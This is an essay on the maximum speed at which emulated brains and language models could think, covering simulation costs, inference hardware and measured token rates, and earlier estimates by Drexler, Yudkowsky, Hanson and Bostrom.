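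Simulations of this kind still run slower than real time. In 2006, a supercomputer took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second in a network of 22 million neurons with six compartments each. The best recent result comes from the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, according to GeekWire. That makes S about 0.03. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that even much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

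A larger machine could probably run the mouse cortex faster. If the program takes 10,000 steps per biological second, each step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than a message between neighbouring chips takes, so calculation and memory access probably take up most of the time.

Arkhipov also said that a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If each neuron took the same amount of work, simulating one second of the macaque brain's activity would take five or six hours. Simulating one second of a human brain's activity would take more than three days, if the machine had enough memory.

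### Chemistry inside the cell

Voltages are only part of a brain's state. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) also lists ion concentrations, receptor density and phosphorylation patterns. Phosphorylation, the attachment of phosphate groups, switches many proteins on or off and helps determine how synapses change when an animal learns.

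The way to simulate chemistry that takes the least computation is to track concentrations. For example, two substances A and B might combine at a rate k[A][B], where k is a constant and the brackets stand for concentrations. The program then needs only a few numbers per compartment, however many molecules there are. The roadmap allows for 100 metabolites in each compartment, or 1,000 substances once it includes proteins. The time step stays at 0.1 milliseconds, so the extra chemistry adds many operations to each step but doesn't increase the number of steps that must run in sequence. With metabolites alone, each neuron would need 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly the peak output of one V100 GPU.

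Concentrations become a poor description when there are very few molecules. Many synapses sit on small knobs called spines. At a typical resting calcium concentration of 100 nanomolar, a spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres contains only about six free calcium ions. Its chemistry then depends on random encounters between individual molecules.

If the positions of protein complexes matter as well, the roadmap's time step drops to one microsecond. Simulating a single neuron in real time would then take about 10¹⁹ operations per second, more than 20 times Fugaku's peak speed.

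### Individual molecules

Molecular dynamics simulates matter by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom slightly and repeating. The time step must be a fraction of the period of the fastest vibration. *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024) gives a step of about one femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. Programs can often use two femtoseconds if they treat the fastest-vibrating bonds as rigid.

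A machine simulating tissue in real time with two-femtosecond steps would have to finish each step in two femtoseconds. Light travels 0.6 micrometres in that time. If all its parts had to exchange data at every step, the machine would have to be smaller than a typical bacterium.

Processors would be too slow even if each exchanged data only with its neighbours, which might avoid this limit because many forces between atoms fade quickly with distance. At the bond-energy limit of about one femtosecond per switch, a circuit running in real time could switch only twice per step. The roadmap allows a thousand arithmetic operations per molecule per step, and even one multiplication requires a long chain of gates. If the whole chain were shortened to 100 switches, the simulation would still run 50 times slower than real time. A 3 GHz processor that completed one step every clock cycle would take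 nearly two days to simulate one second. No conventional computer made of ordinary matter could therefore simulate a brain atom by atom in real time.

Actual simulations are far slower. *Markov State Models for Tracking Reaction Dynamics on Catalytic Nanoparticles* (2026) reports simulating 6.7 nanoseconds per day for 4,939 atoms on 64 processors, with half-femtosecond steps. At that rate, simulating one second would take about 400,000 years. Anton 3, a supercomputer designed for molecular dynamics, can simulate about 20 microseconds in a morning, so one second would take more than 20 years of continuous running.

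The largest simulations are also tiny by biological standards. They had passed 10¹² atoms, according to *A Theoretical Examination of Diffusive Molecular Dynamics* (2015). That many atoms of watery tissue would fill about 10 cubic micrometres, less than 1% of the cell body of a neuron 15 micrometres across.

Some methods take longer steps. Grouping atoms into larger grains can extend the simulated time more than a hundredfold. *Score dynamics* (2023) uses a trained model to take steps of picoseconds, about a thousand times longer than ordinary steps. At one picosecond per step, a 3 GHz processor that completed a step every clock cycle would still run 333 times slower than real time.

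Zanichelli and colleagues think molecular dynamics will mainly help researchers work out how ion channels behave, so that simpler models can use the right numbers. They don't expect emulations to use it directly.

### Slow processes that might matter

Most brain models leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their inputs. They also tend to leave out hormones and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Nobody knows how much of this an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues count validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of known neuromodulators and related signalling molecules.

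Most of these processes are slow, so they would probably not lower the maximum speed by much. AI Impacts quotes the roadmap as saying that calcium signals in glia take seconds or longer, so a simulation could use coarser time steps for them. Even at S = 1,000,000, a simulation would have 100 nanoseconds for each update of a process that needs ten updates per biological second. Simulating these processes could still take a lot of extra computation and memory, and the maximum speed would fall if a slow process turned out to depend on the motion of individual molecules.

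Learning is harder to leave out. The hardware estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues exclude long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built to those estimates couldn't form new memories. Brains also grow new connections and lose old ones over days or weeks. At S = 1,000,000, a day's worth of rewiring would happen every 86 milliseconds, which would be hard to do on a machine whose speed comes from fixed circuits.

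These questions are hard to settle because the simulations are slow. Simulating one day of learning would occupy the whole Fugaku supercomputer for a month at the speed of its mouse cortex simulation.

### What work on flies and mice has shown

The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which researchers have a complete adult connectome, a wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on it have correctly predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits involved in feeding and grooming. Some of these models use little more than the wiring and integrate-and-fire neurons, which is encouraging for simple models. A single FPGA can already simulate a fly-sized network, so hardware is not an obstacle at this scale.

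A few correct predictions about reflex-like behaviour don't show that the model reproduces the rest of the fly's brain. Researchers would need to compare the model with a living brain, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Recordings alone may not be enough, because different circuits can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure how the others respond.

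The mouse simulation is mainly evidence about computing. It is built from databases of cell types and connections and doesn't copy any individual mouse's brain. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the total, and people have checked only about 2% of its neurons. According to a summary by Neulite, the project that produced the simulation software, the model uses "perisomatic" neurons, whose voltage-dependent channels are near the cell body. Their dendrites are passive, so they can't produce their own electrical spikes as real dendrites can.

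The simulation also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov warned in GeekWire that a model can run well on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, so faster computers alone won't be enough. The 12 landmark simulations it compares represent connections well but have had little testing against behaviour. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* likewise concludes that the fidelity of a personal brain model depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure.

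### Replacing the biology with its function

Someone building a fast mind could avoid simulating most of this biology. If a piece of tissue detects edges in an image, a short program can replace it, and the program's speed doesn't depend on ion channels.

Carlsmith used this idea for a separate estimate of the brain's computing power. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ operations per second to match their speed. Carlsmith's middle guesses are that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex, and that matching human performance fully would take 100 times more computing. Those guesses imply 10¹⁴ operations per second for the visual cortex. If it contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per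 second. Carlsmith calls some of these inputs "very made-up", but the result falls within the range estimated by counting spikes.

A functional shortcut requires knowing what the tissue computes. Even in vision, which is unusually well understood, the network performs only one of the visual cortex's jobs. Much of the appeal of emulation is that it avoids this problem. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a sufficiently detailed copy could work even if nobody understood how its parts produce intelligence. Each functional shortcut gives up some of that advantage because it depends on understanding the part it replaces.

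Training a neural network to imitate the tissue could partly make up for gaps in understanding, but it would require a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that highly predictive models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist.

A functional copy may also fail in unfamiliar situations. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. This would be a serious failure in an emulation of a particular person, though it may not matter in a machine that only has to think well.

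### A body and surroundings at the same speed

An emulated brain also needs something to sense and control. A robot's body would be far too slow for a fast mind, so the machine would have to simulate a body and its surroundings at the same speedup as the brain.

Researchers disagree about how accurately the body must be simulated. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one view, that movement skills depend on the original limbs and muscles and moods depend on the body's hormones. The opposing view is that people can lose limbs or replace sense organs without becoming someone else, so a body with working inputs and outputs would be adequate. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an early emulation could manage with such a body, although it might need time to learn to use it.

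The roadmap estimates that simulating surroundings that would convince all the senses, at human pace, would take several hundred trillion operations per second. Realistic images account for most of this. Simulating all the sound in a room two metres wide takes at most 16 trillion. A detailed simulation of the body's muscles might take another hundred trillion.

These amounts are negligible compared with the roadmap's 10¹⁸ operations per second for a spiking brain. But if Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is closer to the truth, the simulated world could need about half as much computing as the brain. It would also need more as S rises. At S = 1,000, convincing surroundings would take several hundred quadrillion operations per second, about as much as Fugaku can perform.

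The time available for each update would be a tighter constraint than the total computation. Realistic touch may need about a thousand updates per second. At S = 1,000,000, each update would have to finish in a nanosecond, as would each step of a spiking network with one-millisecond steps. Images at 30 frames per second would leave 33 nanoseconds per frame, or 100 ticks of a 3 GHz clock. On today's GPUs, just launching one routine takes about 2.5 microseconds, which would limit S to about 400 for touch and 13,000 for vision.

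A fast mind could make do with a less detailed simulated environment. Text requires almost no computing, so the mind could read, write and program at full speed with little more than a simulated keyboard and screen, and slow down when it wanted richer surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that people would find a merely adequate environment confining. At a speedup of S = 1,000,000, an emulated person left in one for five minutes would experience nearly ten years there.

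## How fast language models can run

The best measurements of how fast artificial thinking runs today come from large language models, because they are the most capable machines that think without copying a brain and companies constantly measure their speed.

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. To choose a token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, each of which needs the output of the layer before. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model normally can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. For a model with 80 layers, an answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 80,000 layer computations, one after another.

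### The least time per token

Each layer contains weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that the model learned in training. A GPU keeps them in separate memory chips and has to read them again for every token. With only one user, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Splitting each layer among several GPUs shortens the reading, but the GPUs then have to stop several times per layer to add up their partial results. The time per token is therefore at least

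number of layers × (time to read a layer's weights + time to synchronise the chips).

Llama 3 70B, an openly published model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. At two bytes per parameter, it fills 140 gigabytes. An H100 GPU reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so a single H100 would need 42 milliseconds per token, even if it had enough memory to hold the model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise gives a limit of a few tens of tokens per second for a model of this size on one GPU.

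For larger groups of GPUs, *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes four synchronisations per layer, each taking about 2(√N − 1) microseconds among N GPUs. With 26 GPUs, each layer takes 20 microseconds to read and 33 to synchronise, so eighty layers take 4.3 milliseconds.

| H100s | Reading weights | Synchronising | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 |
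| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 GPUs, adding more makes the model slower, just as extra processor cores eventually slowed the brain simulations. When Erdil lets the number of GPUs vary, the top speed of a large model grows only as the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth doubles the speed. Cutting the message delay to an eighth quadruples it. Speed also falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger runs about a tenth as fast.

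Estimates for the same model can differ widely because they assume different delays. Erdil's more detailed calculation includes the time to launch routines on the GPUs and start each exchange between them, which comes to at least 43 microseconds per layer. It gives the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a maximum of 122 tokens per second on H100s. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) assumes a delay of only 4.5 microseconds per layer and estimates 776 tokens per second on 128 somewhat faster chips.

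These overheads slow models in practice, though engineers can reduce them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user. The H100 GPU reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the slower L4 reached 81%, because the main processor couldn't launch routines fast enough to keep the H100 busy.

### Measured speeds

NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* reports the fastest result here for a large model on a few ordinary GPUs. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so the GPUs have far less to read.

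Cerebras, a company that makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, has offered fast models since 2024. In *Cerebras Inference*, the programmer Willison (2024) got an answer at 1,833 tokens per second, close to the company's stated figure for Llama 3.1 8B. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that Cerebras now also runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable. The fastest system in the table is a small model that the chip company Taalas wired permanently into silicon.

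| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Undisclosed | Standard service | About 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | 70 billion | Cerebras | 450 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Undisclosed | Cerebras | Up to 750 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | 400 billion | 8 Blackwell GPUs | Over 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 8 billion | Cerebras | 1,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | Over 17,000 |

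Ordinary GPUs are still getting faster at this work. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, whose size is also undisclosed, has an Ultrafast mode that runs on Blackwell GPUs and writes up to eight times faster than the standard mode (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (November 2026) reported a speed 42% higher than a reading about a month earlier on the same Nvidia rack, so the gain probably came from software.

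### Batching and the price of speed

Companies rarely run a model as fast as they could, because it is cheaper to serve many users together, which is called batching. An H100 can do about 600 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one two-byte weight, but generating one user's token takes only two operations per weight. The GPU can therefore use each weight for about 300 users before arithmetic takes longer than reading.

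In Davies and colleagues' model, 128 chips can run Llama 3.1 405B at 776 tokens per second for one user, or at 28 tokens per second for each of about 12,000 users. Serving the 12,000 users produces 434 times as much text in total. With one user, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic are active at most 1% of the time.

Slowing the 70-billion-parameter model from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second for each user lets it produce nearly 30 times as much text per unit of energy when conversations are short. The saving is smaller for long conversations because the machine has to store and reread a record of each one. For the 405-billion-parameter model, these records take up 504 gigabytes for 32 users with 64,000 tokens each, which is more than the model's weights take up at one byte per weight.

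Customers pay more for smaller batches. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. Fast mode doubles GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Drafting several tokens at once

A second, smaller model can shorten the chain of steps. It quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This pass takes little longer than producing one token because the large model reads its weights only once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text has exactly the same probability distribution as text produced by the large model alone.

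If each drafted token has a probability α of acceptance, and the small model drafts γ of them, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this is 2.95. If drafting each token takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, the cycle takes 1.4 times as long as one pass, so text appears 2.1 times faster. Erdil estimates a similar doubling for Llama 3.1 405B.

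Rejected tokens waste some arithmetic, but the chips had plenty of spare capacity. The main weakness is that α depends on how predictable the text is, so drafting probably helps least with the most original thinking.

Mercury 2, a model from Inception Labs, departs further from the usual order by refining many tokens in parallel. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed it as the fastest model in mid-2026, at 939 tokens per second. HyperNova 60B, a model with 60 billion parameters, came second at 436.

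### Keeping the weights inside the chip

Cerebras stores weights on the wafer itself instead of in separate memory chips, and can read them about 6,000 times faster than an H100 can. Huxiu's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) says that this memory takes up half the wafer's area but holds only 44 gigabytes, compared with 288 on a Rubin GPU. Moving from a 5-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process wouldn't increase the capacity, because this type of memory cell has stopped shrinking.

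Large models therefore need many wafers. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters in 93 layers. At four bits per weight, each layer takes 16 gigabytes, and the model fills 59 wafers. Each token passes through the wafers in sequence, and each hop takes about 2 microseconds.

Those hops alone take about 118 microseconds per token, which limits the speed to 8,500 tokens per second. Reading every weight once would add another 71 microseconds. Cerebras advertises 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models of this size. At those speeds each token takes up to a millisecond, so most of the time must go to other things, such as arithmetic and moving results within each wafer. While one wafer works on a token, the other 58 work on other people's requests, which raises throughput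 but doesn't make a single answer faster.

Nvidia has also adopted on-chip memory. Its Groq 3 LPX rack, built around chips that use it, is already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

Taalas goes further and builds the weights into the circuits. Its 815-square-millimetre HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B about nine times faster than Cerebras did in 2024. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) points out that the chip can run only that model, although owners can adjust it with small sets of additional weights. BestHub reports some loss of quality because Taalas compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits.

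At the HC1's density, a model with 3 trillion parameters would need 375 chips. According to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a simulated group of chips ran DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at about 12,000 tokens per second. This hardware would be a poor fit for a mind that needed frequent retraining, but the approach has attracted a large manufacturer, AMD. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported the acquisition in August.

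### From tokens to a speedup over people

People handle words at very different rates, so the ratio of a model's speed to a human's depends on which human rate is used. The table uses round figures for people and assumes that three words make four tokens. Its fourth row uses the rate of human thought implied by the forecast AI 2027.

| Human activity | Human tokens per second | S at 68 tokens/s | S at 750 tokens/s | S at 17,000 tokens/s |
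|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, 40 words per minute | 0.9 | 76 | 840 | 19,000 |
| Speaking, 150 words per minute | 3.3 | 20 | 225 | 5,100 |
| Reading, 240 words per minute | 5.3 | 13 | 140 | 3,200 |
| Thinking, by AI 2027's standard | 11.5 | 6 | 65 | 1,500 |
| Careful writing, 1,000 words per day | 0.05 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 370,000 |

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* uses 10 tokens per second as human reading speed, which would suit a fast reader. The choice of activity can change S by a factor of about 250, far more than the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

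Models read much faster than they write, so comparing a model's writing with human reading is also misleading. All the tokens of a document are available from the start, so the chips can process them together. By Erdil's formulas, eight H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama could read a 90,000-word book in about six seconds. A person would need more than six hours, which makes S about 3,500 for reading.

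The time to finish a whole task is a better basis for S, and that time depends on how many tokens the model writes. Suppose a problem takes a person ten minutes and a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. At 750 tokens per second the model takes 27 seconds, so S is 22. If it tries an approach that fails and writes 100,000 tokens, S falls to 4.5.

Delays outside the model reduce the gain as well. An agent that writes software has to wait while its programs run. If a task takes 100 seconds and the agent spends 20 of them waiting for tools, writing tokens 11 times faster cuts the total only to 27 seconds. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast model couldn't finish in less than 20 seconds.

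In Er's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tokens 11 times faster than Fable 5 but finished Humanity's Last Exam only 7 times faster. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes to answer the exam's 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects, and Fable took 78 hours and 27 minutes. If both models wrote the same number of tokens, fixed delays making up 6% of Fable's time would explain the difference. Sol may also have written more tokens. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times faster than ordinary Sol.

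These figures mean little if the answer is wrong. The 8-billion-parameter Llama writes 250 times faster than Fable 5, but there are many problems it can't solve at any speed, and S has no meaning for those. Having it try a problem thousands of times helps only if there is a way to pick out the right answer.

### The speeds that AI 2027 assumes

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, has the leading company running 300,000 copies of its research model in early 2027 at an average of 230 tokens per second, which it treats as about 20 times human thinking speed. By the end of the year, the company is running 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second.

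The fastest measured speeds already exceed these levels. GPT-5.6 Sol generates 750 tokens per second, about 65 times human speed by AI 2027's standard. But single-stream tests can't show whether a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies this fast. In August 2026, only selected customers had access to Sol at that speed.

The forecast is less reliable at its fastest setting. It calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters and 250 layers, spread over ten specialised chips, could reach 1,350 tokens per second if communication between the chips took no time. Shen and colleagues found a hardware minimum of 1.4 microseconds per synchronisation for four GPUs. If each layer needed four synchronisations at that speed, they would add 1.4 milliseconds to the forecast's 0.74 milliseconds per token, reducing the speed to about 470 tokens per second. That still exceeds the averages AI 2027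 uses, so the correction has little effect on the scenario.

### How far from the physical limits

Memory and message delays limit how fast a model can run on GPUs long before heat or the speed of light does. Davies and colleagues think coming hardware could reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with long documents, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

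A machine with every weight beside the circuit that uses it could go much faster. Llama 3 70B needs about 320 large multiplications in sequence per token, four in each layer. Adding some 8,000 products in pairs takes 13 rounds, so twenty ticks of a 3 GHz clock, or 7 nanoseconds, is a generous minimum for each multiplication. If the machine is a metre wide, a signal at half the speed of light adds another 7 nanoseconds per multiplication to cross it. Together, these delays come to 4.3 microseconds per token, or about 230,000 tokens per second, a thousand times Erdil's maximum for GPUs. By AI 2027's standard, S would be about 20,000. Shrinking the machine to ten centimetres wouldn't quite double the speed, because switching would then take most of the time.

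Heat wouldn't prevent this. Each token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which use 14 millijoules at the efficiency of chips in early 2025, so the arithmetic would give off about 3.3 kilowatts. But if the weights were in separate memory, fetching them would take about 790 kilowatts at the 3 picojoules per bit implied by Cannell's estimate for GPUs, and the machine would need the memory bandwidth of 10,000 H100s.

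The HC1 is the closest anyone has come to such a design. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, at 17,000 tokens per second, so each large multiplication takes about 460 nanoseconds, nearly 70 times the minimum set by today's clock rates. Neither cooling nor size is the obstacle. Taalas says a whole server uses 2.5 kilowatts, and even if a single chip produced all of that heat, it would give off about 300 W/cm², a tenth of what the best experimental coolers can remove. The 375 chips needed for a 3-trillion-parameter model would fit side by side in a square 55 centimetres wide.

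## Published estimates of the maximum speedup

Most published estimates of the maximum speedup are about a millionfold, often calculated by dividing the speed of electronic signals by the speed of nerve signals. The machines in these estimates range from a cubic centimetre of molecular circuits to fields of silicon hundreds of metres wide, and several would reach a limit well below the stated speed.

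### Drexler's computer in a coffee mug

Drexler made one of the earliest detailed estimates in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Nerve signals travel at under 100 m/s, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Experimental transistors already responded in 12 picoseconds, nearly 100 million times faster than a synapse. Because signal speed gave the smaller advantage, Drexler took it as the limit and concluded that a brainlike electronic device would run about a million times faster than a brain.

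A smaller device could run faster still. Drexler imagined a molecular computer at each of 10¹⁵ synapses, each 0.0003 cubic micrometres in volume and 0.3 cubic centimetres in total. Memory would take up another 0.3 cubic centimetres, and the wires very little. The whole machine would fit in a cubic centimetre, and its shorter signal paths would raise S above 10 million. The molecular computers would also rebuild the synapses as the mind learned, which most later estimates leave out.

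Drexler's cooling calculation is for a larger and slower machine, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug running at S = 1,000,000. It would draw 15 megawatts, and three tons of water a minute would carry off the heat and come out boiling hot. These figures are consistent, since that much heat would warm the water by about 70 degrees. But if the mug is 8 centimetres wide, the water has to remove 300,000 watts per square centimetre of the face where it enters. That is thirty times the figure for a block cooled by water moving at one metre per second. If channels filled half the cross-section, the water would have to move at about 20 metres per second, and pushing it through channels a tenth of a millimetre wide would take a pressure of around 60 atmospheres. This is physically possible, but boiling water couldn't cool today's chips, which become unreliable above about 80 °C.

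The cubic-centimetre machine would be even harder to cool. If it used as much energy per synaptic event as the brain, it would give off 150 megawatts at S = 10,000,000. Cooling as strong as the mug's could remove only 300 kilowatts from something that size, enough for S = 20,000. To reach S = 10,000,000, the machine would have to use 1/500 of the brain's energy per synaptic event, or about 1,900 eV. Drexler thought savings on this scale were possible and calculated that tiny mechanical relays could switch using less than 100 eV. If Cannell's minimum of about 10,000 eV per event is right, the machine would reach only about S = 2,000,000, even ignoring the energy used by its wires.

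### Yudkowsky's million and ten thousand

In a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as a book, Yudkowsky argued that a brain could be made to run a million times faster without shrinking it, cooling it or using reversible or quantum computing. At that speedup (S = 1,000,000), a week would contain about 19,000 years of thought. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's economic models treated machine minds as cheap copies of people that thought no faster.

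Yudkowsky argues that a machine working at the Landauer limit could think a million times faster than a brain while producing no more heat. He combines three ratios: transistors are more than a million times faster than neurons, light is more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and the brain gives off about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as that limit requires.

The speed ratios hold for a machine as wide as a brain, where signal delay would allow S = 1.5 million. The heat ratio is an underestimate, since the brain uses 35 to 70 million times the Landauer limit per synaptic event. But an event may need more than one erasure. At S = 1,000,000, the machine could perform only 35 to 70 erasures per event without exceeding the brain's heat output, even if each took the minimum energy. The 320 erasures of a conventional 8-bit multiplier would raise the machine's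 power to about 90 watts, excluding memory and wiring. That would be easy to cool, so the claim is nearly right for a machine operating close to the Landauer limit, but not for the chips of early 2025, which would need 10 megawatts.

Yudkowsky's more recent figure is much lower because it applies to existing hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person using transistors that already exist. If transistors switch a billion times a second, neurons fire a hundred times a second and each spike takes 1,000 switchings in a row, the result is

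10⁹ / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

The estimate of 1,000 transistor operations per spike counts only operations that must happen in sequence. Some critics objected that computing a spike takes far more operations, but much of that work can be done in parallel. If one multiplication takes about eight clock ticks, 1,000 ticks are enough for about 125 multiplications in a row.

The assumed firing rate is too low for the fastest human cortical cells, which sustained 338 spikes a second in experiments. Using that rate and a 3 GHz clock gives a speedup of about 9,000, so the two corrections nearly cancel. The estimate also leaves out the time signals take to travel between chips, which is a more serious problem. With the fastest axons, message delays between GPUs in one rack limit S to about 1,900. Existing transistors may be fast enough for S = 10,000, but ordinary GPU systems aren't, unless the mind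 can tolerate slower signals.

### Hanson's top cheap speed

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated people. Its chapter *Scales* defines the "top cheap" speed as the highest speed at which emulations could run before extra speed became disproportionately expensive. The cost of an emulation should rise nearly in proportion to its speed over a wide range below that point, because so much of the brain's work happens in parallel. The first limit therefore binds at the top cheap speed.

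One of Hanson's two estimates of the maximum speedup assumes that signal delay is the limit. Based on the ratio of electronic to nerve signal speeds, an emulation the size of a brain could then run between one million and 300 million times faster than a person. The lower figure applies if the emulation has to deliver even its fastest signals on time.

The other estimate uses the time a neuron takes to react, which is at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds. If a parallel program needed 10,000 of these cycles to work out a neuron's response, it would take

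10,000 × 1.5 picoseconds = 15 nanoseconds,

and the speedup would be

20 milliseconds / 15 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 million.

Ten thousand cycles is a reasonable allowance for a simple neuron. A simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds would need 200 steps to cover the 20 milliseconds, which leaves 50 cycles per step. A neuron with many branches and ion channels would probably need more. The assumed cycle time is much more optimistic, because it applies to single transistors rather than whole processors. On a 3 GHz processor, 10,000 cycles take 3.3 microseconds, and the speedup S falls to 6,000.

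Hanson adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling cost too much for owners to use such fast circuits profitably. This condition matters because, with ordinary cooling, heat and signal delay would together limit even a machine that needed only 20 watts at human pace to about 140,000 times that pace.

Below a certain speed, slowing an emulation further saves little money. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an emulation's speed halves its computing cost but leaves the cost of storing its brain unchanged. Hanson used rough figures for the brain and the relative prices of computing and memory to estimate the slowest worthwhile speed at about a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth.

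On today's GPUs, cost would rise in proportion to speed over a much narrower range. The 1,250 H100s needed to hold a brain's synapses would have enough memory bandwidth for S = 41 if the simulation read each synapse once per second of simulated time. Any lower speed would require the same hardware. Above 41, the cost would rise in proportion to speed until message delays became the limit, at about 1,900 in the strictest case.

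### Bostrom's examples and the two-million figure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of very large speedups in his book *Superintelligence*. He imagines an emulation at S = 10,000 that reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At S = 1,000,000, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage.

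The arithmetic in these examples is roughly right. At S = 10,000, a book that takes a person six hours would take about two seconds, and at S = 1,000,000, eight hours contain just over 900 years. Bostrom also describes a dropped teacup that takes several hours to reach the carpet at S = 10,000, but a cup that fell from a table would take only about 65 minutes. A three-hour fall would have to start nearly six metres up.

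The passage describes what such speeds would be like without deriving them from a design. It assumes only "fast hardware", so readers can't check its figures against a particular machine's heat output or width.

A 2018 handbook chapter calculates a figure of two million by dividing the speed of signals in computers, 200 million m/s, by their speed in an axon, 100 m/s. This figure is higher because it uses the speed of light in optical fibre instead of a typical signal speed on a circuit board. Like the other signal ratios, it applies to a machine the size of a brain. In a hall 100 metres wide, the same signals would limit S to 3,000. The chapter suggests that the first emulation might run at ordinary human speed.

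### Splitting a brain among a million machines

In one online discussion, a commenter guessed that spreading an emulation over a million machines could make it about 500,000 times faster. Each machine would simulate a small cube of brain and exchange data with the machines simulating the six adjacent cubes. The 500,000 is the speedup over one machine, not over a person. If one 3 GHz processor runs a brain 33,000 times slower than real time, a million of them would reach only S = 15 by this estimate.

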